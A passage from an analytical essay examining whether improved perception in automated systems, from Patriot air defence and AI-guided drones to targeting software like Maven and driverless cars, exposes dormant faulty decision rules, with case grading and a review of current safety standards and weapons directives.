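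Thule fails the three-part test. The missing exclusion mattered only because the radar was so powerful, but the Air Force had installed the radar and its processing together, so there was no earlier period when a weaker radar kept the fault dormant. The error was also one of perception, since the equipment labelled the moon as a possible attack and the people responsible for the response decided correctly. The case therefore does not qualify for even the lowest grade, "decision fault only".

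It does show that a more sensitive sensor can pick up things its designers never considered, which is Wright's main point. In later false alarms, good sensors helped prevent harm. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) describes how a faulty chip at NORAD generated reports of missile launches in June 1980. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders could call off further action because radars and satellites showed nothing unusual.

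### Patriot moves from aircraft to missiles

At Thule, people decided how to respond to radar warnings, but the US Army's Patriot system can launch missiles on its own. Patriot's mission changed a great deal after the first units received it in January 1984. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later led a study of its mistaken shootdowns. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army originally intended Patriot to defend against aircraft.

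Patriot's radar follows each object as a *track*, a series of positions from which the software works out speed, height and direction. The software compares the track with stored criteria to classify the object, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Track classification and IFF are part of perception. The decision layer consists of the rules of engagement, the software that controls firing, and the crew.

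Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic suited that job because a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where its radar detects many more objects, some of them hard to classify.

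Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first instructed crews not to use it, a deliberate limit that weakened as the mission changed. Upgrades from 1988 onwards allowed Patriot to attack short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to control each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles.

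There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident in the system. It then assigned less experienced crews and cut their training, although he warned in 1992 about relying on automatic mode.

### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles

The United States and its allies deployed up to 62 Patriot fire units for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the units were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a jet should have been safe from them as long as the software classified it as a jet.

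On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and began its descent to an airfield in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Both airmen died. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found several causes:

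- The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they had to cover many types of missile around the world. The Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry thought that the Army should have narrowed them to threats known to be in Iraq.
- The Tornado did not reply to the battery's encrypted IFF signal, probably because of a power failure that its crew had no warning of. A correct reply would have prevented the classification.
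- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it also had no direct link to its headquarters and no full picture of the aircraft nearby.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry, and the software might have changed its classification if they had waited. Hawley puts the available time at less than 10 seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. In a minute, the crew would have had some time to radio the neighbouring battery that relayed messages to headquarters, but in 10 seconds they would have had almost none.

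After this shootdown, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so they could check a target again before the system fired. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Later in the campaign, it falsely reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

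The weapon was a PAC-3, a new type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to search for its target as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile to find, but a US Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the PAC-3 hit it and killed the pilot.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar but does not identify the source. Some people suggest that several Patriot radars with overlapping coverage interfered with one another. This is an inference, but it is plausible given how many units were deployed. If it is correct, adding radars made the overall perception worse.

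American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the other two were these false engagements, which killed three people. The mistakes made up 18% of engagements because there were so few real missiles, not because the classification software was wrong almost one time in five. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each shootdown. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and Patriot had engaged all of them, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of the total.

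The Defense Science Board also notes that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1, but Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack. There were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. The earlier calculation for a weapon that searches a larger area showed the same effect.

### Faults that earlier tests had found

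Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and crew training and operating procedures did not cover it. Developers kept looking for technical solutions and assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. The Army let crews go on believing that the system would never confuse an aircraft with a missile.

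Hawley has a personal stake in this history, since he had predicted trouble and was later asked to explain it. But the Defense Science Board also found that Patriot relied too heavily on automation, and recommended giving operators more control. It gave weight to other causes too: IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the air-defence systems shared too little information. The Board cautioned that there were often too few data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

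The Army responded with a major software upgrade and tested it with soldiers in 2006. Dropped tracks, lost network connections and other conditions like those behind the 2003 shootdowns were still far too frequent in the test, as were mistaken attacks on simulated friendly aircraft. The crews' training had fallen behind, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed to these problems. An Army assessment concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the training standard required, so the upgrade had increased the need for skilled operators.

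By 2017, the Army had added more checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

The firmest response came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft however the software classified them, but units often had too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrived, so Patriot was in effect out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested.

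### How far Patriot supports the claim

Patriot fits part of the pattern well. Its reach and speed increased, but its rules and training did not keep up, and people died after the Army had seen signs of the problem in tests. An early Patriot had no role against ballistic missiles, so it could not have mistaken the F/A-18 for one it was meant to attack. Each new class of target that a system can recognise gives it another way to misclassify something harmless.

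The claim concerns a faulty decision rule that stays harmless until better perception triggers it, but in both shootdowns the perception failed. In one, the software classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and in the other it reported a ballistic missile where there was none. Accurate perception would have prevented all three deaths without any change to the decision rules.

There were also faults in the decision layer. Crews had learned to fire early and trust the software, and making a launcher ready could fire a missile without further decision. These faults existed before the shootdowns, so both cases pass the first part of the three-part test. They fail the second because the main check on the automatic mode in the 1980s was a written instruction not to use it. They fail the third because the trigger was an error in perception, not an improvement in it. Both cases therefore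 get the lowest grade at most, and they fit even that grade loosely.

The PAC-3's seeker is the example that comes closest to supporting the claim. Until the final approach, the missile was flying towards a target that did not exist, and without its own seeker it might have passed the F/A-18 harmlessly. The seeker could find an aircraft but apparently could not tell that it was the wrong target. This would be a partial case if the Army had added the seeker to a missile that already followed the same rule, but the seeker was part of the new missile's design. No published test shows that an older Patriot missile would have missed the jet.

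Patriot's history supports a broader warning that a limit can disappear when a system gets a new mission, even if nobody decides that the old reason for the limit no longer applies. Hawley's studies had found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, but ballistic missiles made it necessary while friendly aircraft were still present.

### The Red Sea, Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Mistaken shootdowns have continued, but public accounts of the most recent ones give too little detail to judge what went wrong. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, notes that the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s in December 2024, during operations in the Red Sea. That fact alone does not show whether the cause was a perception failure, in which the ship's systems misidentified the jet, or a bad decision, in which the systems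 identified it correctly and the crew fired anyway.

The Navy's investigation can support the claim only if it shows which of these happened and what had changed beforehand. A new radar or software version that let the ship track more objects would be relevant if an existing firing rule then triggered on one of them. A failed IFF reply would count against the claim, because better perception would have protected the crew.

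On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait during the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) states that all six crew members ejected safely, that Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. This mix of threats resembles the conditions that Hawley considered difficult for Patriot, but the resemblance is not evidence that Patriot or any other automated system fired.

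Press reports suggest instead that a pilot shot down the jets. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* summarises preliminary assessments that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles. If this is correct, an automatic ground battery did not cause the losses, although the pilot may have relied on a faulty radar picture or wrong information from the ground. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service list the three jets as lost to friendly fire, which confirms the type of loss but does not establish its cause.

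To grade the Kuwaiti case, investigators would need to establish who fired, what the displays showed, whether the F-15Es' IFF equipment was working, which rules allowed the attack, and whether any sensor or software had recently changed. Without an official finding on these points, there is no basis for blaming automation or counting the losses as evidence for the claim.

The same is true of an American F-16 that another US aircraft shot down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and was in good condition, and a full investigation is under way. Toropin reports that the Pentagon will call such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The term covers both a pilot who mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy and one who identifies it correctly but fires on a mistaken order, so it does not separate perception failures from decision faults.

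## Weapons and targeting systems limited by what they can recognise

An air-defence battery searches a sky that contains little besides aircraft and missiles, but a weapon that searches the ground flies over lorries, farmhouses, clinics and people. Which of these are safe from it depends heavily on what its sensor can detect.

### A seeker that responds only to radar

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* describes loitering munitions as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensor data to hover over, detect and explode into targets. One of the oldest is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). IAI's brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous" weapon that finds and attacks enemy radars after launch.

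The Harpy's seeker is a radio receiver. A radar transmits pulses with a recognisable frequency, length and spacing, and an anti-radiation seeker typically compares the pulses it receives with a stored list of enemy radars. If it finds a match, it works out the direction of the source and the munition dives at it. Buses and people don't transmit such pulses, so a Harpy can fly over a crowded market without attacking it, even if its software has no rule against doing so. This kind of seeker reduces the number of false engagements in the earlier calculation because few objects on the ground could be mistaken for a target.

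This poor perception protects only people who are far from any radar. A seeker of this kind may home in on the wrong radar, as happened in Iraq in March 2003, when an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile that hit the radar of an American Patriot battery. It also cannot detect people near the right radar. If an air-defence radar stands beside a clinic, the munition will still attack the radar, and only a person checking the site before launch could prevent that.

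A camera can register almost anything. A 2023 post by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts the Harpy with the Russian Lancet-3, which can attack various kinds of objects, some not necessarily military. Of the 24 loitering munitions examined in the study behind the post, 14 had target profiles that included people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

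A weapon that can lock on to people and vehicles raises legal questions that hardly arose for the Harpy's seeker. The law of war forbids attacking anyone who is clearly surrendering. A surrendering radar crew can switch off its radar, leaving the seeker no signal, but a camera-guided weapon would have to tell raised hands from hands holding a rifle. It would also have to identify how people are using an object. A pickup truck looks much the same whether it carries mortar shells or a family, whereas a radar that guides missiles has few civilian uses.

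The rule of proportionality is even harder to apply. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and neither seeker assesses this. A commander using a Harpy can often make the judgement beforehand, because enemy radars are few and their positions may be known. But if the weapon can attack any vehicle it finds along a road, the commander cannot know who will be near that vehicle.

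General-purpose AI models recognise more, but this does not solve the problem. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that when the company Vals AI asked leading models to mark military targets in battlefield images, the models also marked civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers.

Designers who give a weapon a broader seeker can also change the rules for how it attacks. When IAI developed the Harop, a larger relative of the Harpy with a camera, it also gave a human operator control over the attack, so a deliberate limit replaced the perception limit. The change from Harpy to Harop therefore doesn't show what happens when a perception limit is removed and nothing replaces it.

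*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that common definitions of autonomous weapons are broad enough to include anti-radiation missiles, which armed forces have used for decades. The good record of these older weapons is little evidence of whether a weapon with a camera could safely be given the same freedom to attack, because the older weapons could hardly recognise a civilian object. The ICRC (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others by target type, area, duration and situation. A limit on target types would put in writing the kind of restriction that the receiver on the Harpy, an anti-radiation weapon, imposes by design.

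### Machine vision on drones in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft. The pilot watches a video feed and steers the drone into the target, but jamming or a hill can cut the link just before impact. With machine vision, the pilot still chooses the target by marking it on the screen, but the software then tracks it and steers the drone through the final stage, even if the link fails.

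The distance at which these systems can recognise targets grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.

The longer range has mixed effects on safety. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and 1 km in 36. The extra 25 seconds give the pilot more time to notice a mistake and turn the drone away if the video link holds, but if the link is lost, they give a civilian more time to walk up to the target while nobody can intervene. The area within range also grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 11 times as large at 1 km as at 300 metres. This matters mainly if the software, rather than the pilot, picks the target.

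Even a pilot who formally chooses the target may depend on the software. Martyshchenko's report on Ukrainian units, *«Знайшов – уразив»*, quotes a description of software that puts a box around a target a kilometre away, even when the pilot may not see the target. A pilot who approves that box is relying mostly on the software's judgement.

Targeting software has often been poor at recognising objects. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, the American military's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Current software may be much better. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they leave the final decision to a human operator.

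Ukrainian forces could already combine a chip that recognised targets with one that flew the drone, according to an interview with GZERO Media from early 2025 or before, but they did not let the combination attack by itself because it made too many mistakes and produced too many false positives. This deliberate limit depends on a perception limit, so the stated reason for keeping a person in control disappears once recognition improves. But that person could also notice that a soldier had dropped his rifle, which software that has become better at recognising tanks might not detect. Better recognition could therefore remove a safeguard, though this is a forecast that no documented incident yet confirms.

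Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. The journal calls the experiment a one-off and says Ukraine's rules prohibit full autonomy at the final stage.

If the account is accurate, the order is a good example of a rule whose danger depends on perception. "Destroy everything" is a fairly narrow order when the software can recognise only tanks, but it becomes extremely broad if the software can recognise people. The test does not qualify for a grade because its only source is a company that sells drones, and the account describes no attack on a civilian or change of sensor.

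### What investigators found in Russian drones

Recovered hardware is better evidence than a maker's claims, but Ukraine recovered most of it and has an interest in how people interpret it.

| Drone | Hardware reported | Link to an operator | Reported choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Shahed-136 | Camera, Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, radio modem | Yes, up to 150 km | An operator can steer manually |
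| V2U | Chinese-built computer with a Jetson Orin processor | Not clear | Software identifies and selects the target |
| Molniya | Camera, Jetson Orin computer, no antenna | None found | People choose the site, software the object |

The Shahed details come from Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (2025), and Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* summarises the Ukrainian military intelligence report that describes the V2U. All three drones carried the same family of processor, so investigators cannot tell from the processor alone who chose the target. A missing antenna is stronger evidence that no pilot was involved, but a drone without one could also be flying to fixed coordinates. Investigators need the software to rule that out.

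On 6 July 2026, Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it was meant to choose its exact target, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer was not encrypted, so they could read which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other recovered drones contained its Jetson Orin modules.

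Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that about six drones flew together and none transmitted radio signals. It also notes that the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The case for autonomy is fairly strong, but it relies on Ukrainian officials' account of code that outsiders have not published.

According to Kramer, the drone crashed into a wall as it tried to reach the station, so a navigation or perception failure seems to have caused these three deaths. With better perception, the drone might have passed the wall and reached the propane tanks, where the explosion could have killed more people, or fewer if nobody was close. The more serious fault was that people ordered an attack on a petrol station. No upgrade is known to have exposed an older rule, so the case gets at most the lowest grade, "decision fault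 only".

Ukraine and Russia are both moving towards weapons that select their own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing such systems in Russian-held Crimea, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons, cites Ukrainian intelligence on drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves. Such intelligence claims do not show how often the weapons choose the wrong target.

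### When an air force runs short of targets

A targeting staff can be limited in much the same way as a seeker. Here, perception is finding and identifying targets, and the decision layer is the approval rules, which set who counts as a target, how carefully somebody must check, and how many civilian deaths are acceptable. An air force can bomb only what its intelligence officers have identified, so even permissive rules do limited harm if targets are scarce.

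Israeli officers have said that their air campaigns in Gaza used to run short of identified targets. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the military used to identify about 50 targets there a year. During the war of May 2021, he said, new software produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. Kochavi was praising the system, so he had no reason to understate the change.

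The most detailed claims about the war that began in October 2023 come from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the check was often only to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that about 10% of the identifications were wrong and that, early in the war, the military accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) repeats the figures for checking time and the length of the list as reports, which is still appropriate.

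The checking time matters because the list is long. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At one hour per name, it would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work. That many targets would put heavy pressure on any approval rule written for 50 a year.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently and that it does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since a database can also rank people. The rest is about whether officers followed the written procedure, which the denial cannot settle. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in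 the military domain* (2026) says that the organisation has separately documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

If the officers were right, Gaza fits only part of the claim. A shortage of targets had limited the harm and software removed that shortage, which meets the second and third parts of the test. The first part requires the unsafe rule to have existed already, but The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the first day of the war the Israeli military authorised officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, far more than it had usually allowed before. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that it had acted lawfully.

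The number of available targets and the amount of permitted harm therefore rose together, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The case does not qualify as partial, because the rule that led to most of the harm appears to have been new. It belongs in the lowest grade at most, and only for strikes where the intelligence had identified the target correctly. If a tenth of the identifications were wrong, those errors were perception failures that better recognition would have prevented.

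### Thousands of targets in Iran

The United States has been more open about its software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles available and order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq.

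The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The White House said that all of them were legitimate military targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a statement reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools, which he did not name, cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans always made the final decision.

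The software's contribution is less clear. The Washington Post, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it. Many targets had also been on American lists for years, so the pace of the strikes shows how fast the staff could process targets but not how many the software had found.

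On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The title goes further than the article's findings, the first of which is that the intelligence was old. American databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017 and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.

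The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people who planned the strike because the analyst's tool wasn't connected to the official target database. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian harm reduction team from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it.

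Officials disagree about how much the software was to blame. Those who spoke to the New York Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports much the same. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* adds that staff had treated the school as a fixed military site, a kind of target for which current AI tools play a smaller part. Officials cited in the later Bloomberg account included overreliance on AI among the causes. Members of Congress were asking for the review in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

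Minab does not fit any of the three grades. The people and software involved had a false description of the site, and an accurate one would have taken it off the target list. The school had been in the database as a military target for years, so no perception limit had been protecting it. Faster processing may have mattered, since it left less time for checks. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the process run faster than people can validate its steps. That concern is about approval and would apply even if the software's recognition had not improved.

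### Fewer mistakes or more attacks

Minab also strongly supports the humanitarian argument for better recognition. According to Erfan, Palantir later gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed, which could save a school if it works. Kramer reports a broader version of the argument, that weapons should one day be required to carry AI because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot check what it will hit. The same argument applies to friendly forces, since accurate recognition would have prevented the Patriot deaths of 2003.

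Human Rights Watch has called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In reply, the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers could still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in a remote desert or on the high seas. On this view, deliberately limiting where the weapon operates can make up for what it cannot recognise.

Opponents can accept that recognition is improving and still object to how commanders use it. Opinio Juris describes an era of "mass precision", in which attacks become faster and more numerous under the promise of accuracy. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Total harm can then rise even as the share of mistakes falls, as it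 did for the weapon that searched a larger area. It can also rise without any mistakes, if software correctly locates thousands of junior fighters at home and the rules permit attacking each of them while he is with his family.

The disagreement is therefore about whether new targets replace old ones or add to them, which recognition scores don't measure. Civilians are safer if better recognition lets an air force hit one launcher instead of bombing a whole district, but they are in more danger if it bombs the district anyway and also strikes a thousand newly identified houses.

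Investigators could use strike records to separate the effect of better recognition on expected civilian harm from the effect of looser approval. For each proposed target, they would need to know what the software detected, which version was in use, how long a person spent on the check, how much civilian harm staff expected and what any strike did. The proposals that staff rejected would matter as much as those they approved. Investigators could then apply one fixed approval rule to the targets found before and after an upgrade, compare the expected harm, and repeat the comparison with the rule that was actually in force.

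Armed forces have understandable reasons to keep most of this secret. An enemy who knew what the software fails to recognise could use that knowledge to hide launchers, and one who knew the accepted number of civilian deaths could place a headquarters among more civilians than that. The records could also expose commanders to prosecution.

In some cases there may be no record of whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024, American strikes in Iraq and Syria killed a man named al-Rawi, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. A senior official said at the time that AI had helped select targets for those strikes. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, reports that the military now says it cannot tell whether a particular strike relied on machine learning.

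## What current rules require when sensors or perception software change

Standards or laws could require an armed force to record which software it used in a strike, and could also require someone to re-examine a machine's decision rules whenever its perception improves. When engineers fitted a car with a better night camera but kept its rule that a pedestrian facing away from the road will not cross, would any current standard or law have made them re-examine that rule?

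### Two standards for driverless cars

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cars that cause harm while working as designed (a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers parts that malfunction). It distinguishes two kinds of weakness. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the old camera's inability to recognise people in the dark. A specification insufficiency is a wrong or incomplete design, such as the pedestrian rule. Neither does harm until something in the scene, called a triggering condition, sets off the bad behaviour. For the pedestrian rule, that is a person standing at the kerb with his back to the road.

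These terms describe a dormant decision fault almost exactly. A performance insufficiency keeps the triggering condition from reaching a specification insufficiency. But the standard treats both insufficiencies as sources of danger and has no category for one that keeps the other from taking effect.

Under ISO 21448, engineers who modify a design must analyse the modified version. The analysis covers the whole driving function, so in principle it includes the unchanged rule. In practice, much depends on which scenes the engineers retest. The standard lists better sensors among the ways to reduce risk, so they would probably record the new camera as a fix for a known weakness and repeat the scenes where the old camera failed. The old car crept past the man at the kerb without hurting him, so his scene is listed as safe and nothing marks it for retesting.

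UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is based on the safety case. The developer must keep it up to date for as long as the product is in use, and an independent assessor examines it. After a change, the developer identifies and revises the claims and evidence that the change affects.

This impact analysis follows the links in the safety case. The claim that the car detects pedestrians at night depends on the camera, so it needs new evidence. The claim that the car correctly predicts what pedestrians will do may rest on daytime tests. It is linked to the night camera only if someone noticed that the old camera kept the rule from running after dark. UL 4600 also requires developers to measure how the product performs in service, which might reveal the fault later.

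Both standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer makes them compulsory.

### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It has two parallel texts. One is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

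The approval text, apparently to be numbered 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Countries normally have six months to object to such a regulation, so it will probably take effect in early 2027.

Under the draft global regulation, the manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that the system is "free from unreasonable risk", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It must also have its safety management audited, fit a data recorder and report "critical and significant occurrences" once the vehicles are on the road. Japan's co-chair of the working group explained in March that the drafts rely more on these duties than on pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley's *A New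 Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global text sets no single performance threshold.

For the car with the new camera, a safety case has an advantage over a fixed test. On a test track, the car would detect a dummy pedestrian sooner than before and pass more easily. A safety case has to cover what the car does after it detects somebody, although the manufacturer and the approval authority largely decide how closely to examine that behavior.

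UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates, requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying how an updated system interacts with others in the vehicle and for assessing whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. This comes close to requiring them to re-examine the decision layer, but they could comply by confirming only that the planner still receives data in the right format.

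In-service reports may come late, because the upgraded car could pass hundreds of people at 50 km/h before one of them turned round, and until then there might be no occurrence serious enough to report. The working group expects to revise these provisions. Its plan for future work, on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, lists safety cases and in-service monitoring among existing items that need amendment or improvement, and puts system updates on another list of topics. The motoring federation FIA calls the texts "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

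### American recalls

US federal law requires no comparable step before deployment. A company can change the cameras or perception software of a whole fleet without NHTSA's approval, although some states attach conditions to their permits. The global technical regulation will not change this by itself, because a country that votes for one must consider adopting it into its own law but does not have to do so.

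The main federal safeguard is the recall, which begins after somebody finds a defect. Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. A recall can correct the decision layer, as Waymo's did with the old rule about blocking school buses. It also makes the result public, which none of the other regimes does routinely. But a recall would have helped the man at the kerb only if the company had noticed the fault before he stepped into the road.

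### Robots that work near people

ISO 10218:2025 requires a risk assessment of the whole robot installation, including the arm, its tool, the safeguards and the tasks people perform nearby. Any modification that could affect safety requires revisiting that assessment.

This works fairly well for the robot described earlier, whose more precise sensor let people come closer while it worked. The installer has to recalculate the minimum distance using an assumed walking speed, so that assumption is easier to see than the car's pedestrian rule, which is embedded in software. The installer can still reuse the old speed without checking how fast people in that factory walk. The assessment normally stays with the installer and the employer.

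The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, goes further for some changes. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the duties of a manufacturer. A modification counts as substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so somebody has to recognise the danger first. The original manufacturer must also not have foreseen or planned the modification, which would exclude the manufacturer's own scheduled sensor upgrade.

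### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains the main American rules for autonomous weapons. Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

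Sensors are not on that list. New perception software might count as a change to the algorithms, but a new camera counts only if it changes something that is on the list. Suppose the drone that could not recognise vehicles at night selects its own targets and gets a thermal camera. If officials approved it for daylight only, night is a new environment and they have to review it again. If they approved it for use at any hour because nobody thought to exclude the night, the camera does not change its intended environment. The directive's test is based on what people intended the weapon to do, so it protects a deliberate limit much better than a perception limit.

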